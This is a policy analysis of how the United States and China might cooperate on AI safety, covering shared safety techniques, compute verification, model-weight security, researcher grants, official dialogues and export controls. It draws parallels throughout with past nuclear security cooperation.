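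China began working with Russia's weapons institutes in the early 1990s, and by 1994 Hecker's team thought it might have received Russian help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American export controls fail if China buys a restricted chip from another supplier, but a good lock on China's weapons makes Americans safer even if it comes from Russia. In that case, though, Americans lose a chance to learn how China controls its weapons.

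### Which AI safety techniques can rivals share?

Some AI precautions are as easy to explain as the first PALs. For example, a developer could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, and a rival could adopt the rule from a description alone. Others require joint engineering, and some would also help a rival build more capable models.

| What sharing involves | Examples | Main danger |
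|---|---|---|
| Explaining an idea or agreeing on a document | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, outline standards for guarding weights | Governments may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Joint engineering | Ways to verify how much computing power a developer has used | Exposed weaknesses and hidden back doors |
| Handing over tools that also improve models | Unpublished training methods, some tests of hacking ability, shared computing power | A more capable rival |

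Bucknall and colleagues assess each area of research by whether cooperating on it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge cooperation to be easier on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model testing.

Verification is promising because it often means confirming something the developer has already declared, such as the amount of computing power behind a training run. That need not help anyone build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory, limited the planes to certified sensors with a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could likewise use instruments that reveal only agreed information. But the inspectors might still notice how a data centre is protected, and one country could hide a flaw in a jointly designed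 instrument to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether. One of its examples of the risk is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce highly rated ones. This method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to promote Communist Party ideology. Developers can also use a test of a model's hacking skills to train models to hack. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally led to more efficient model designs.

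One objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most of this themselves. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished advances, but Chinese developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, so discussing the basic method would give them nothing new. The decision to share should depend on how much a rival would learn beyond what it can already read.

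RAND prefers to discuss subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and thresholds for dangerous behaviour. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's regulations on AI systems required in some form when RAND published its advice.

RAND also draws on the history of PALs to argue that experts should get to know each other now in case their governments need to cooperate later. If Ding is right, governance meetings may not be enough, because they bring together officials and policy specialists rather than the engineers who would do the work. Verification research would be better preparation. It needs engineers from both countries, and much of it would do little to improve either side's models.

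AI researchers in rival countries also start with more contact than warhead designers had. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors. Software is also easier to share than knowledge of warheads, because a researcher can download a testing tool and run it without meeting its author. American export rules generally exempt published information, but a private exchange of technical data with a Chinese laboratory might need a licence. These advantages matter less inside the leading companies, which keep many of their methods secret.

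### Helping a rival guard its models

Guarding model weights is the closest AI equivalent to guarding Soviet uranium. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download them. Better security would therefore protect only models whose developers had not released the weights.

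Much of the practical work on weight security concerns American companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, drew on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compare four ways to improve security at AI developers:

- Congress could pass a law that sets security standards for high-risk developers and backs them with inspections and penalties.
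- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet security standards.
- An industry body could certify developers that agree to follow its rules.
- The government could offer voluntary help, such as sharing intelligence about threats, testing companies' defences and vetting their staff.

Mitch and colleagues expect the law to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden, and voluntary help to provide the least security because companies could ignore it. The law would work somewhat like export licensing, while the voluntary help resembles a cooperative security programme. The two could reinforce each other, since a small company that had to keep out foreign spies would probably need government help.

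Very little of this help would suit a Chinese developer. To test its defences, American officials would have to look for ways to steal its models, and the company would have no reason to trust them with the results. Vetting its staff would require personal information about them. American intelligence agencies might also want Chinese model weights to remain easy for them to steal.

Shared standards are more realistic. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common methods for storing weights in tamper-resistant hardware and for letting a third party check the security without seeing the weights. Each country would build and run its own system, as countries already do with international encryption standards. Cooperating would still make some American spying harder, so it would make sense for the United States only if it worried more about terrorists or other third parties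 stealing Chinese models than about losing its own access to them.

Sharing AI models that improve computer security is harder still. Unlike a PAL, which cannot fire a warhead, a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It gave access to organisations that wanted to strengthen their systems, eventually about 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Sharing the repairs is safer. When someone fixes a flaw in widely used software, Chinese users can install the update too.

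### Grants for AI researchers

Nobody appears to have made a detailed proposal for an AI equivalent of the grant programmes for Soviet weapons scientists. One reason is that leading AI researchers are very well paid and companies in their own countries compete to hire them, whereas Russian scientists wanted the grants because their pay had collapsed.

A crash in AI investment could change this by putting many experienced people out of work at once. Most would probably find other software jobs, so a grant programme would make sense only for a few specialists, such as people who know how to train models for hacking or biological research. A government would need to identify them before the crash, which the United States often had not done in Russia.

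### Where contact between the United States and China stands

The American and Chinese governments' most visible joint achievement in nuclear security is a training centre outside Beijing. They agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened in 2016. A Chinese state agency runs it and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. Official American involvement has since lapsed. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, attributes this to competition between the two countries. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters was "essentially nonexistent".

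Unofficial talks continued on 28 and 29 July 2026, when NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, reports that the experts discussed using AI to test security plans and track nuclear material. They agreed that people must remain involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern its use in nuclear security.

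The participants could not commit their governments to any of this. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes an earlier series of unofficial projects between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts, from 2014 to 2020. Hecker believes the projects improved both countries' understanding of nuclear terrorism. But he also cites a 2020 review in which Brad Roberts found that similar dialogues had helped each side understand the other but had not produced lasting policy changes or much more trust.

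Official talks on AI are newer. The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start another dialogue. After they met again in Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, which also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications too, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

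These are plans to talk, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Bessent has since said that the dialogue has begun, according to an 11 November report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves little else. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake. Chinese officials would need to find out quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from US officials would help only if the company had already told the US government and Chinese officials believed the explanation. The two countries would also need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report. Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, as Bucknall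 and colleagues propose, would be a good early task for the dialogue.

### Should the talks include export controls?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts that excludes export controls. They point to the Geneva meeting, where the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They also think each country should adopt safety measures for its own benefit, not in exchange for a concession. If the United States offered chips in return for safety measures, China would have a reason to delay precautions it might otherwise have taken.

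People who want tighter controls can also support this separation. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, favours stricter controls on China but wants a dialogue limited to AI safety. The end of the nuclear laboratory programme is another argument for the separation. The Cox committee began with an export dispute about satellites and rockets, and the laboratories lost their contacts with China even though their joint work had nothing to do with either.

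Others could object that keeping safety talks separate from chip controls is unrealistic. American chip controls are meant to slow China's AI development, so Chinese officials may doubt that the same government wants to help make Chinese AI safer. Chips are also one of the few things the United States could offer in return for real limits on dangerous AI, and leaving them out of the talks would give up that influence.

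AI safety and export controls are already closely linked in practice. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that China and the United States discussed AI in September during consultations on trade and the economy. The technical work also overlaps, because a method for verifying how much computing power a developer uses could help enforce either a safety agreement or an export rule.

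The case for separation is strongest for incident warnings and the exchange of safety practices, because both countries benefit even if neither gets anything else in return. It is much weaker for an agreement to limit the training of powerful models. Each government would need to know how many chips the other had, and China would almost certainly ask why it should accept a limit while the United States was also restricting its supply of chips.
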